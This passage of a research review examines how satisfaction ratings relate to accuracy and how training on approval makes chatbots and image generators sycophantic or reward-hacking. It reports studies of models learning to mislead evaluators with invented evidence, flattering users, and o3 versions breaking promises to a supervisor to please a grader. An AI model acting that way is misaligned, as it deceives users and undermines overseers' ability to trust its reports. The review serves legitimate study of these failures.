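The two agreement rates add up to 1 + c. If 80% agree with the first statement and 40% with the second, the sum is 120%, so c is 20% and p is 75%. The calculation assumes that everyone else has a definite view and reports it.

But p is still only the share of people who believe that nothing is missing. To see how much this limits the repairs, let n be the share of users who notice an error and k the share of those who approve the image anyway out of courtesy. If users who miss the error approve the image as often as a faithful one, at the rate a0, the false approval rate is

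a1 = (1 − n) × a0 + n × k

Suppose that 90% of users who miss an error approve the image (a0 = 0.90), and that everyone who notices it would reject the image if they answered frankly, but half approve out of courtesy (k = 0.50). For a glaring error that 80% of users notice, removing courtesy cuts false approval from 58% to 18%. For a subtle error that only 10% notice, it cuts false approval from 86% to 81%. The remaining approvals come from users who missed the error, so they would give the same rating to a neutral interviewer or on an anonymous form.

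## Satisfaction with agreeable and definite answers in text

Even with a neutral interviewer and an anonymous form, researchers studying images have to decide which pictures are wrong, and people can disagree about that. This is easier with text, because researchers can ask a chatbot questions with known answers and mark its replies right or wrong. They can also instruct one model to be blunt with some users and flattering with others, or replace a true answer with a false one in the same style, and see how the ratings change.

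### Agreeable answers

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They instructed the objective persona to put accuracy first and not to give way just because a user insisted, the soft-sycophantic persona to lead with agreement and raise concerns gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona never to tell users they were wrong. The baseline persona had no extra instructions.

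The researchers tested all four personas on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles often. After each answer, a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three topics with one of the personas and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.76 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the baseline. The last column of the table gives each persona's lead over the objective one after statistical adjustment.

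| Persona | Accuracy without pressure (general knowledge) | Accuracy under pressure (TruthfulQA) | Lead in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | 0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 0.52 |

The four personas were about equally knowledgeable, but they differed greatly in how well they stood up to a user who was wrong. The persona that did this best got the lowest satisfaction ratings. Participants also trusted its information and reasoning less than the baseline's, giving it an average rating of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the baseline.

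However, participants in this study had no opportunity to reward accuracy, because they discussed social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics, none of which has a right answer. The objective persona was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while the sycophantic ones were instructed to be warm, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the persona did it. Participants rated satisfaction by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so acquiescence may have raised all four averages, but that wouldn't explain the gap.

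The hard-sycophantic persona was 51 percentage points less accurate under pressure than the baseline, with no detectable difference in user satisfaction. One reason may be that the baseline was already very agreeable. On one test, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. If ordinary training already makes a model this agreeable, users may not notice when it becomes more so. Users would then rate a blunt model lower, but their ratings would not distinguish a model that usually keeps its answer under pressure from one that almost never does.

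Another 198 people wrote two emails, a complaint about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average. Their final quality didn't differ detectably between personas, so blunt feedback had no measurable advantage, though the tasks may have been too easy to reveal one.

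Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to separating agreement from tone. They gave their chatbots identical instructions on tone and style, and varied only how each one responded to the user's views. Five hundred people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance.

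People who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. In another of the team's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for understanding and care, by about half a standard deviation, and for recognising their strengths, by almost three-quarters. They didn't rate it detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A specific question about the advice may therefore be less sensitive to flattery than a general question about satisfaction.

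The appeal of agreement also lasted. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, so novelty is unlikely to explain the appeal. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Agreement tends to sound warmer, so identical instructions don't guarantee an identical tone. Personal advice also can't be checked against a correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether people preferred worse answers.

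*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives a more direct test, because its participants worked on a task with a measurable result. In this experiment, 24 students each tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with help from an ordinary chatbot and the other with a sycophantic version. On a scale from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (full repair), they averaged 49% with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and most didn't notice a difference. A sample this small could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but the difference in results was large enough to detect easily.

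In the researchers' tests, an AI judge rated the sycophantic and ordinary chatbots about equally accurate on open questions, such as what a particular setting controls. But on questions that contained a mistaken assumption, it judged the ordinary chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one 23% of the time. For example, a student might ask how to fix underfitting, where a model has learned too little from its data, when the model has a different problem. A chatbot that accepts this diagnosis will seem helpful, because the student would need to know the right diagnosis to see what is wrong with the advice.

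### Definite answers

When a chatbot lacks the information to answer a question, it can guess or refuse. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how people rate correct answers, false answers and refusals. They prepared one of each for 36 questions from TruthfulQA. The 599 participants each saw 18 of the questions, each with one response. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, and the rest were half correct and half false. Some groups saw refusals with a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

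| Response | Satisfaction (1–5) | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.7–3.8 | 3.9–4.0 |
| False answer | 3.0–3.1 | 3.1–3.2 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 in 18 | 1.9 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 in 18 | 1.4 | not asked |

People were 0.7 to 0.8 points less satisfied with false answers than with correct ones, but 1.1 to 1.8 points less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare. When refusals were frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

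Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value a definite answer even when they recognise it as less accurate. The averages support only a weaker claim, because false answers scored slightly above the middle of the accuracy scale, so participants probably believed many of them. Someone who is convinced that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis has no reason to be dissatisfied with an answer that confirms it. To test whether people like answers they know are wrong, the researchers would have to look only at each participant's satisfaction with false answers that he or she had rated as inaccurate.

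The wording of the rating question may also have lowered the scores for refusals, because participants rated how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer", and a refusal doesn't contain one. Participants also hadn't chosen the questions they saw answered and had nothing to lose by accepting a false answer. A patient asking about a medicine might appreciate a refusal more.

The study's averages show how a product that collects a rating after every response could reward guessing. Suppose that a system can answer 14 of 18 questions correctly and doesn't know the other four. If it guesses and gets all four wrong, its average satisfaction is about

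(14 × 3.75 + 4 × 3.0) / 18 ≈ 3.6

If it refuses those four without giving a reason, the average is

(14 × 3.75 + 4 × 1.24) / 18 ≈ 3.2

The system that guesses scores 0.4 points higher, although 22% of its answers are false and the other system gives no false answers.

After the last question, participants also rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was competent, trustworthy and useful. These ratings didn't differ detectably between systems that refused and the one that never did. A company that surveys users at the end of a session might therefore find that refusals don't affect satisfaction, while one that counts thumbs-down clicks under each response might find that they lower it a lot. Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty did rate the system that never refused 0.4 points higher than the others. They were also worse at distinguishing correct answers from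 false ones, so they may need refusals more than other users do.

### Clear explanations and relevant answers

An answer can also satisfy people by making them feel they understand something. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this feeling matches what people have learned. They showed 200 people wavy line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Coloured highlighting was supposed to mark that stretch. Researchers who study AI explanations call such highlighting faithful if it shows what the model used. This differs from faithfulness to a prompt, but users face the same problem because they can't tell whether the highlighting is right.

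Each participant saw highlighting that overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted how the AI would classify 20 more. Those with fully correct highlighting got 69% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% at 85% overlap, a drop that could be due to chance, 54% at 70% overlap and 52.5% at 55% overlap.

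Participants' belief that they understood the AI fell less than their accuracy did. Of those who saw fully correct highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. Nobody in the last two groups predicted more than 15 of the 20 graphs correctly. Between the best and worst highlighting, participants' advantage over guessing fell by almost nine-tenths, while the share who thought they understood fell by a little more than a third. This comparison is rough because the two measures use different scales, but many participants felt they understood a rule they couldn't apply.

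Even when the highlighting was fully correct, participants' ratings of it correlated at only 0.28 to 0.43 with how well they predicted. With 51 people in that group, the lower figure is barely distinguishable from zero. At the other levels, most correlations were close to zero. In the two worst groups this was almost inevitable, because nearly everyone was guessing and their scores differed mainly by luck. The group with 85% overlap is more informative, because some people in it still predicted well, yet most of the group's ratings were unrelated to their scores.

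Baer and colleagues also split the group with fully correct highlighting by prediction accuracy. Ratings correlated weakly with accuracy among those who got at least 16 graphs right and essentially not at all among the rest. These subgroups had only 23 and 28 people, and the researchers treat the ratings as exploratory. If the pattern holds, ratings are least informative about the people an evaluator most needs to find, those who have misunderstood.

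The graphs were artificial and meant nothing to the participants, but a person using a search engine has a real question and can at least judge whether the answer addresses it. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of AI overviews, the generated summaries above search results. In a laboratory, 31 people rated the summaries for 554 searches on assigned tasks. About 5,400 users of a commercial search engine rated the summaries for 6,589 of their own searches.

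The researchers then scored the summaries with several automatic tools and compared the scores with users' ratings. Answer relevance is how directly a summary addresses the question. Context relevance is how well the source material fits the question. Faithfulness, which some tools call groundedness, is how far that material supports the summary. The table gives the range of correlations across the tools. The figures for the commercial search engine come from the 1,318 searches the researchers set aside for testing.

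| Automatic measure | Correlation with satisfaction, laboratory | Correlation with satisfaction, search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 0.12–0.29 | 0.23–0.32 |
| Context relevance | 0.03–0.23 | 0.01–0.10 |
| Faithfulness or groundedness | 0.04–0.14 | 0.03–0.08 |

Based on the squared correlations, answer relevance accounted for at most about 10% of the variation in user satisfaction. Faithfulness accounted for no more than 2% in the laboratory and less than 1% on the search engine. Users were somewhat happier with summaries that addressed their question, but their ratings were almost unrelated to whether the sources supported the summaries.

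These figures may understate how much users care about faithfulness. The tools make mistakes, which weakens any correlation, and if nearly all the summaries were faithful, faithfulness varied too little to correlate strongly with satisfaction. The researchers had no answer key, so they left out a measure of correctness that needed one, but they included an AI judge that scored correctness without a key. Its scores correlated with satisfaction at 0.07 in the laboratory and 0.29 on the search engine. The second figure is as high as some of those for answer relevance. But the same judge's scores for clarity and coherence correlated almost as strongly with satisfaction on the search engine, so its correctness scores may have reflected the general quality of the summary.

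Satisfaction also depended on factors that these measures don't cover. One user searched for "Conference poster layout", spent 43 seconds on the summary and then complained that it was too verbose. A verbose summary could still be relevant, accurate and fully supported by its sources.

### When ratings and correctness come from the same outputs

These four studies differ in how closely they connect a user's rating to the correctness of what the user saw.

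| Study | What people rated | How researchers assessed correctness | Same outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Discussions of opinions | Separate factual questions | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | Each response | Known answers | Yes |
| Baer and colleagues | The explanations as a whole | Known position of the peak or valley | Yes, with one set of ratings per person |
| Wang and colleagues | Each search summary | Automatic scores without an answer key | Yes, but correctness uncertain |

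Only the refusal study has both a satisfaction rating and a known answer for each response, and its ratings followed correctness more clearly than those in the other studies. People were noticeably less satisfied with false answers, even though nobody told them which ones were false. This is evidence that satisfaction carries some information about accuracy. But average ratings don't give the false approval rate, which depends on how many false answers scored 4 or 5.

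The search study found a much weaker connection, perhaps partly because errors were less frequent and less serious. Nahar and colleagues made half of the definite answers false on the main point, while a working search engine probably makes fewer errors, many of them in minor details. Even if users responded to each error in the same way in both settings, the correlation would be lower on the search engine. The search ratings are closer to what companies collect, while the experiment gives a better idea of how people respond when an answer is plainly wrong.

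### Agreement in images

The results on pushback don't transfer directly to images, because a picture doesn't respond to objections. A picture can still confirm a mistake, though. In the debugging study, the sycophantic chatbot did worse when the student's question contained a false assumption, and an image prompt can contain one too. Someone who asks for "a Viking warrior in a horned helmet" will probably be pleased to get the horns, although there is no good evidence that Vikings wore them in battle. A more accurate picture with a plain helmet would seem wrong to that user, much as the picture of a Sudanese Arab did to the participant who left it out of a collage.

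The search findings also resemble those of the raven survey, where a default image that had little to do with its prompt scored badly but the picture without the raven did not. In both cases, people seem to have responded more to the output's general subject than to the accuracy of its details. The comparison is loose, because a search user has to look up the sources to check a summary, while anyone could notice the missing raven by comparing the picture with the prompt.

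Findings about refusals are harder to apply to images, because image generators almost always respond to an unfamiliar word with a picture. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that if a generator asked what "greagoft" meant, users might rate that reply below a good-looking picture of something else. But users might also be more forgiving than the participants in that study, because a question, unlike a flat refusal, gives them a way to get what they wanted.

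The tone of a message that accompanies an image can affect how people rate the image. Many people now make pictures inside a chatbot, which can add a cheerful message such as "Here is your woman with a raven on her head" to a picture without a raven. A user who reads the message first may be less likely to check the picture. Researchers could test this by showing people the same picture with that message, with a neutral one and with none, then asking how satisfied they are and whether the picture contains a raven.

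## What happens when models are trained on approval

If raters overlook a missing raven, or notice it and don't mind, a model trained on their ratings may leave out ravens more often.

### From ratings to a new model

Training on approval starts with people rating or comparing outputs. A reward model learns to predict their judgements, because training involves far more outputs than people could rate. The generator then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

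Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, describe how many image reward models learn from pairs. The reward model gives each image a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

fits the choices people made. If 60% of raters prefer image A, its score should end up about 0.41 higher than B's.

Many recent experiments train the generator with an algorithm called GRPO. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, then divides the result by the spread of the scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) points out that this exaggerates tiny differences when the scores are close together. Scores of 0.310, 0.311 and 0.312 affect the generator as strongly as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, even if the first three differ only because of noise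 in the reward model.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between what developers want (such as a correct answer), what people approve in limited time, and what the reward model predicts they will approve. Training optimizes only predicted approval. It can go wrong when people approve faulty outputs or when the reward model gives high scores to outputs that people would reject.

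Reward models seem to learn raters' tastes. Mannering and colleagues found that several models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces, regardless of the caption. The bias was weaker in ImageReward, whose instructions to annotators put the least emphasis on personal taste.

### How a reward selects the wrong image

Suppose the prompt is "a woman with a raven on her head" and the reward is a weighted average of two scores out of 10, one for match to the prompt and one for visual appeal.

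| Picture | Match | Appeal | Reward if match counts 40% | Reward if match counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with raven | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Attractive, without raven | 6 | 9 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Attractive, with raven | 10 | 9 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The third picture scores highest with either weighting, so training doesn't reward leaving out the raven if the generator can reliably draw that picture. But if ravens usually come out deformed, the generator will mostly produce pictures like the first two, and training will favour the one without the raven when match counts for 40%.

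Repeated training can also turn a slight preference among raters into nearly uniform output. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the attractive picture without the raven to the plain one with it. If the generator starts by producing both equally often, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the ravenless picture by 1.5 (60/40), that picture's share of the output rises to 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. By then, the 40% of raters who preferred the picture with the raven would almost never get it.

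*DiverseGRPO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If the reward model's score for an image doesn't depend on how much it resembles the others, training tends towards a generator that makes only the highest-scoring kind of image. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This limits the effect, but they have to choose how strong to make the penalty.

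### Image generators that raise their scores and lose faithfulness

The largest losses appear in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained FLUX, an open image generator, to score higher on HPS-v2.1, a reward model based on the HPD preference data. They used two existing training methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and their own, D²-Align. They then measured prompt faithfulness with GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects appear as described, and the range of art styles the generator could produce on request.

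| Training | Preference score | Prompt faithfulness | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 |
| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP score added to the reward | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 |
| D²-Align, with CLIP score added to the reward | 0.314 | 0.660 | 0.247 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest preference score and the lowest faithfulness and style coverage. It produced almost identical faces for prompts that described different people, and did not follow requests for black-and-white pictures. A separate automatic score for aesthetics also fell, from 6.42 to 5.89, so the images may have become less faithful without becoming more attractive.

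Similar faults appeared in other experiments. In *Pref-GRPO*, the score from an earlier version of HPS kept rising while the pictures became severely over-saturated, and their quality collapsed after about 160 training steps. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a second preference score, which the researchers didn't use for training, rose at first but later stalled or fell. The generator had started adding people nobody had asked for and drifting towards an anime style.

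In an example from Kao and colleagues, the prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, a newer preference model, the generator added an unrequested person to the scene and still got a high score.

ReNO can exploit a reward model without training, one picture at a time. *Bias at the End of the Score* found that using ReNO with HPS or ImageReward turned pictures of people from diverse groups into pictures of White people. Such a picture may still match a prompt that didn't mention race, but it can be inappropriate for its use.

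Many of these failures probably come from the reward model's mistakes more than from raters' tastes. People who like bright colours may not like severely over-saturated ones, and a rater would probably notice if every face looked the same. But raters who see one prompt at a time can't notice repetition across prompts.

### When preference training improves faithfulness

Preference training can also make images more faithful. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found this with a small version of the image generator Janus-Pro in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. GPT-4o scored the images for realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. Consistency included background knowledge. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" called for mooncakes.

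| Model and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Small, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Large, before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Large, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Large, HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| Large, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

All three scores rose for the small model. For the large model, training on HPS improved aesthetics but reduced realism and slightly reduced consistency. One possible reason is that the small model's pictures were so poor that making them look better also made their contents easier to recognise, while the large model had less to gain from this.

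The small model's improvement in consistency also depends on the measure. On a second benchmark, its score for matching the text barely changed (0.506 before training and 0.507 after), and its results on two automatic checks of its pictures' contents got worse during training.

Kao and colleagues found a similar disagreement between tests of prompt faithfulness when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3. For short prompts, the model's score fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on a test called UniGenBench++ but rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on another called TIIF. Much of the gain on TIIF came from drawing text, which rose from 45.7 to 62.0. On UniGenBench++, the score for showing actions fell from 61.1 to 55.5. A developer who ran only one of these tests could conclude that preference training had helped or harmed faithfulness, depending on the test.

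### Repairing the reward

Developers can stop training before the pictures deteriorate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that this doesn't remove the cause. Stopping early also requires a separate measure to show when to stop, because the reward may still be rising.

Adding a reward for faithfulness often helps. Hong and colleagues found that the large Janus-Pro model improved on all three measures when they combined HPS with an object detector that checked for the requested items. Training on the detector alone, however, led to simpler scenes with the objects in the centre. Some pictures also contained duplicated or distorted objects, which a detector can still count as present.

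HPS is also poor at detecting such distortions. Hong and colleagues tested it on 202 pairs of pictures, one with visible faults and one without, and it scored the clean picture higher in only 108 pairs (53%). They built ArtifactReward by using about 200 example pictures to refine the prompt for an AI model that can interpret images. ArtifactReward picked the clean picture 80% of the time. Adding it to HPS raised the large model's realism from 0.475 to 0.661, but consistency remained just below its level before training.

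Chen and colleagues corrected the preference score itself. They noticed that HPS gave a glossy picture a lower score when they added "realistic" to the prompt given to HPS. Their method, D²-Align, learns a general adjustment of this kind before it trains the generator. It recovered most of the lost faithfulness and produced a wider range of styles than untrained FLUX. But none of the eight trained versions they tested matched untrained FLUX on GenEval.

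Another approach replaces the single score with a list of criteria. Kao and colleagues used 256 pairs of images to find written criteria that explained which image people had preferred, and gave each criterion a weight. An AI judge then checked new images against the list. After training with this reward, Stable Diffusion scored 62.7 on UniGenBench++ and 71.6 on TIIF for short prompts, higher than before training or after training with HPSv3. The criteria still come from people's preferences, so they could include a taste for attractive faces, but a developer can read the list and remove such a criterion.

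Kao and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. Participants chose the image from the criteria-trained generator 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. More faithful images can therefore be more popular, at least when the alternative comes from a generator that has learned to exploit its reward.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

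A reward model gives over-saturated images high scores, but people can usually see that something is wrong with them. Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model could also make people approve more of its wrong answers. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, a language model chose one of two answers and argued for it. On APPS, a set of programming problems, another model wrote code. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgements.

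For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For APPS, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people had made in a pilot study. The researchers called the false approval rate the false positive rate.

| Task and reward | False approval before training | False approval after training | Rise |
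|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| QuALITY, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues report in their summary that false approval rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increases were about 59% on QuALITY with the first reward and 62% on APPS. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed.

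The trained models' arguments were more consistent and included invented evidence that people found more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found what they consider major bugs in the QuALITY experiments. The reward models weren't given the passage the question was about, so they couldn't assess whether an answer was right. The model in training was given only the start of the passage, which in about 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could learn to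 make its answers sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used the Arena-based reward. They showed both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training raised the newer model's accuracy to more than 70%, and the original effect disappeared. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, the other QuALITY experiment or the programming experiment. They did find that the programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

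The original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. They dispute whether this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

The original results still show that people approved more wrong answers after training with a reward computed without the information needed to check them. This matters for products whose raters also lack the reference, as when blind users rate a description of a photograph. But the size of the increase on QuALITY shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of training where the model and the reward can both use the relevant information. The APPS result has had less scrutiny, so it is neither confirmed nor refuted.

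### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead.

In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes in the update. Others affected how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so it probably made the problem worse.

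OpenAI's early assessment covers several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. To find out, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without that data and compare them.

OpenAI missed the problem in testing partly because none of its release checks measured sycophancy. The automatic tests gave good results overall, and the trial with users measured whether they liked the model. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in such a trial. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

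After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions earlier. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if trial users liked the model. This commitment addresses the problem more directly than switching to long-term satisfaction does. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot, so asking for ratings later might not have exposed the flattery.

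### Models that side with the grader

A chatbot can also learn to pursue the score itself, even against the user's wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a "grader" rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

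The researchers measured this tendency by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. It reports how often each version broke a promise it had made.

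| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. On questions of coding style, later versions also followed the grader over users more often, though the increase was smaller or less certain on some tests.

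A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, while a reward-seeking model acts on what it has learned about the grader, which may conflict with what users want. To check that their method could distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained separate versions of another model to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

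Training may have made people more common in the image generator's pictures, which could explain why it added a person to the snowball scene even if it learned nothing about a grader. The o3 experiments used coding tasks and described an automated grader, so they don't show that training on satisfaction ratings produces reward-seeking.

If a reward-seeking chatbot treated users' ratings as its score, it would be hard to distinguish from a sycophantic one in ordinary conversations. The two could behave differently on an accuracy test, because the reward-seeking chatbot, if it recognised the test, might answer correctly and then go back to flattering its users.

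## Ways to measure faithfulness alongside satisfaction

Researchers need a second measurement of the same outputs to find out how closely satisfaction ratings track faithfulness. For images, they usually ask people to compare each picture with its prompt. The result depends partly on how those people record what they see.

### One flawed picture in four formats

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues compared four formats for this kind of check in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024). Suppose the prompt is "a woman in a white dress with a black raven on top of her head", and the picture shows everything except the raven.

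| Format | What the annotator does | Possible result for this picture |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Rates how consistent the image is with the prompt, from 1 to 5 | 3, with no record of what is wrong |
| Word-by-word marking | Clicks on each word that doesn't match the image | "black" and "raven" marked, so 13 of 15 words match |
| Yes/no questions | Answers a list of questions derived from the prompt | "Is there a raven?" No |
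| Side-by-side choice | Picks the more consistent of two images | Depends on the other image |

In the overall rating, annotators decide for themselves how serious the omission is, so two people who both notice it might give a 2 and a 4. Word-by-word marking shows where the problem is, but its score depends on which words the annotator connects with the raven. Someone who marks the whole phrase from "with" to "head" leaves only 6 of the 15 words matching, which lowers the score from 87% to 40%. A side-by-side choice can reveal the omission only if the other picture has a raven.

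A language model writes the yes/no questions. In the automatic version that Wiles and colleagues developed, the model first labels every word or phrase that describes something a picture could show, such as an object, a colour or a position. It then writes a question and the expected answer for each label. Labelling first makes the model less likely to skip parts of a long prompt. Another model removes questions that the prompt doesn't support. It discarded 13% of the questions written by an older language model and 2% of those written by a newer one.

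For the raven prompt, the list might be:

1. Is there a woman?
2. Is she wearing a dress?
3. Is the dress white?
4. Is there a raven?
5. Is the raven black?
6. Is the raven on top of her head?

The last two questions make sense only if there is a raven. Counting them as failures gives the picture 3 out of 6, while skipping them gives it 3 out of 4. The answer to question 4 is therefore more informative than the percentage, because it identifies the fault.

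Automatically generated questions can also be wrong. For one prompt that called for a scene without cars, the model wrote a question about whether there were cars. Four pictures that got full marks in word-by-word marking scored 50% to 67% on the questions. Somebody should check the questions before annotators use them.

### How the format changed the results

Wiles and colleagues collected about 108,000 answers from 40 annotators, who spent 2,675 hours on the task. The images came from 2,000 prompts and four models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Google's Muse, and Vermeer, the model that beat SDXL mainly on looks in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Half of the prompts came from existing datasets, and the researchers created the rest to test particular skills, such as counting.

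The table shows how much annotators agreed, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The scores are averages over the models, or over pairs of models for the side-by-side choice.

| Format | Prompts from existing datasets | Prompts for particular skills |
|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word marking | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Overall rating | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Side-by-side choice | 0.45 | 0.55 |

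The two detailed formats produced more agreement overall, but not in every case. For SDXL's images from existing prompts, the overall rating produced agreement of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for yes/no questions.

The format also changed which model scored higher. On the existing prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 0.86 and Vermeer 0.74 with word-by-word marking, but with yes/no questions Stable Diffusion averaged 0.76 and Vermeer 0.84. Annotators answered "unsure" more often when they marked words for Vermeer (44%) than for Stable Diffusion (13%), which may have contributed to the reversal.

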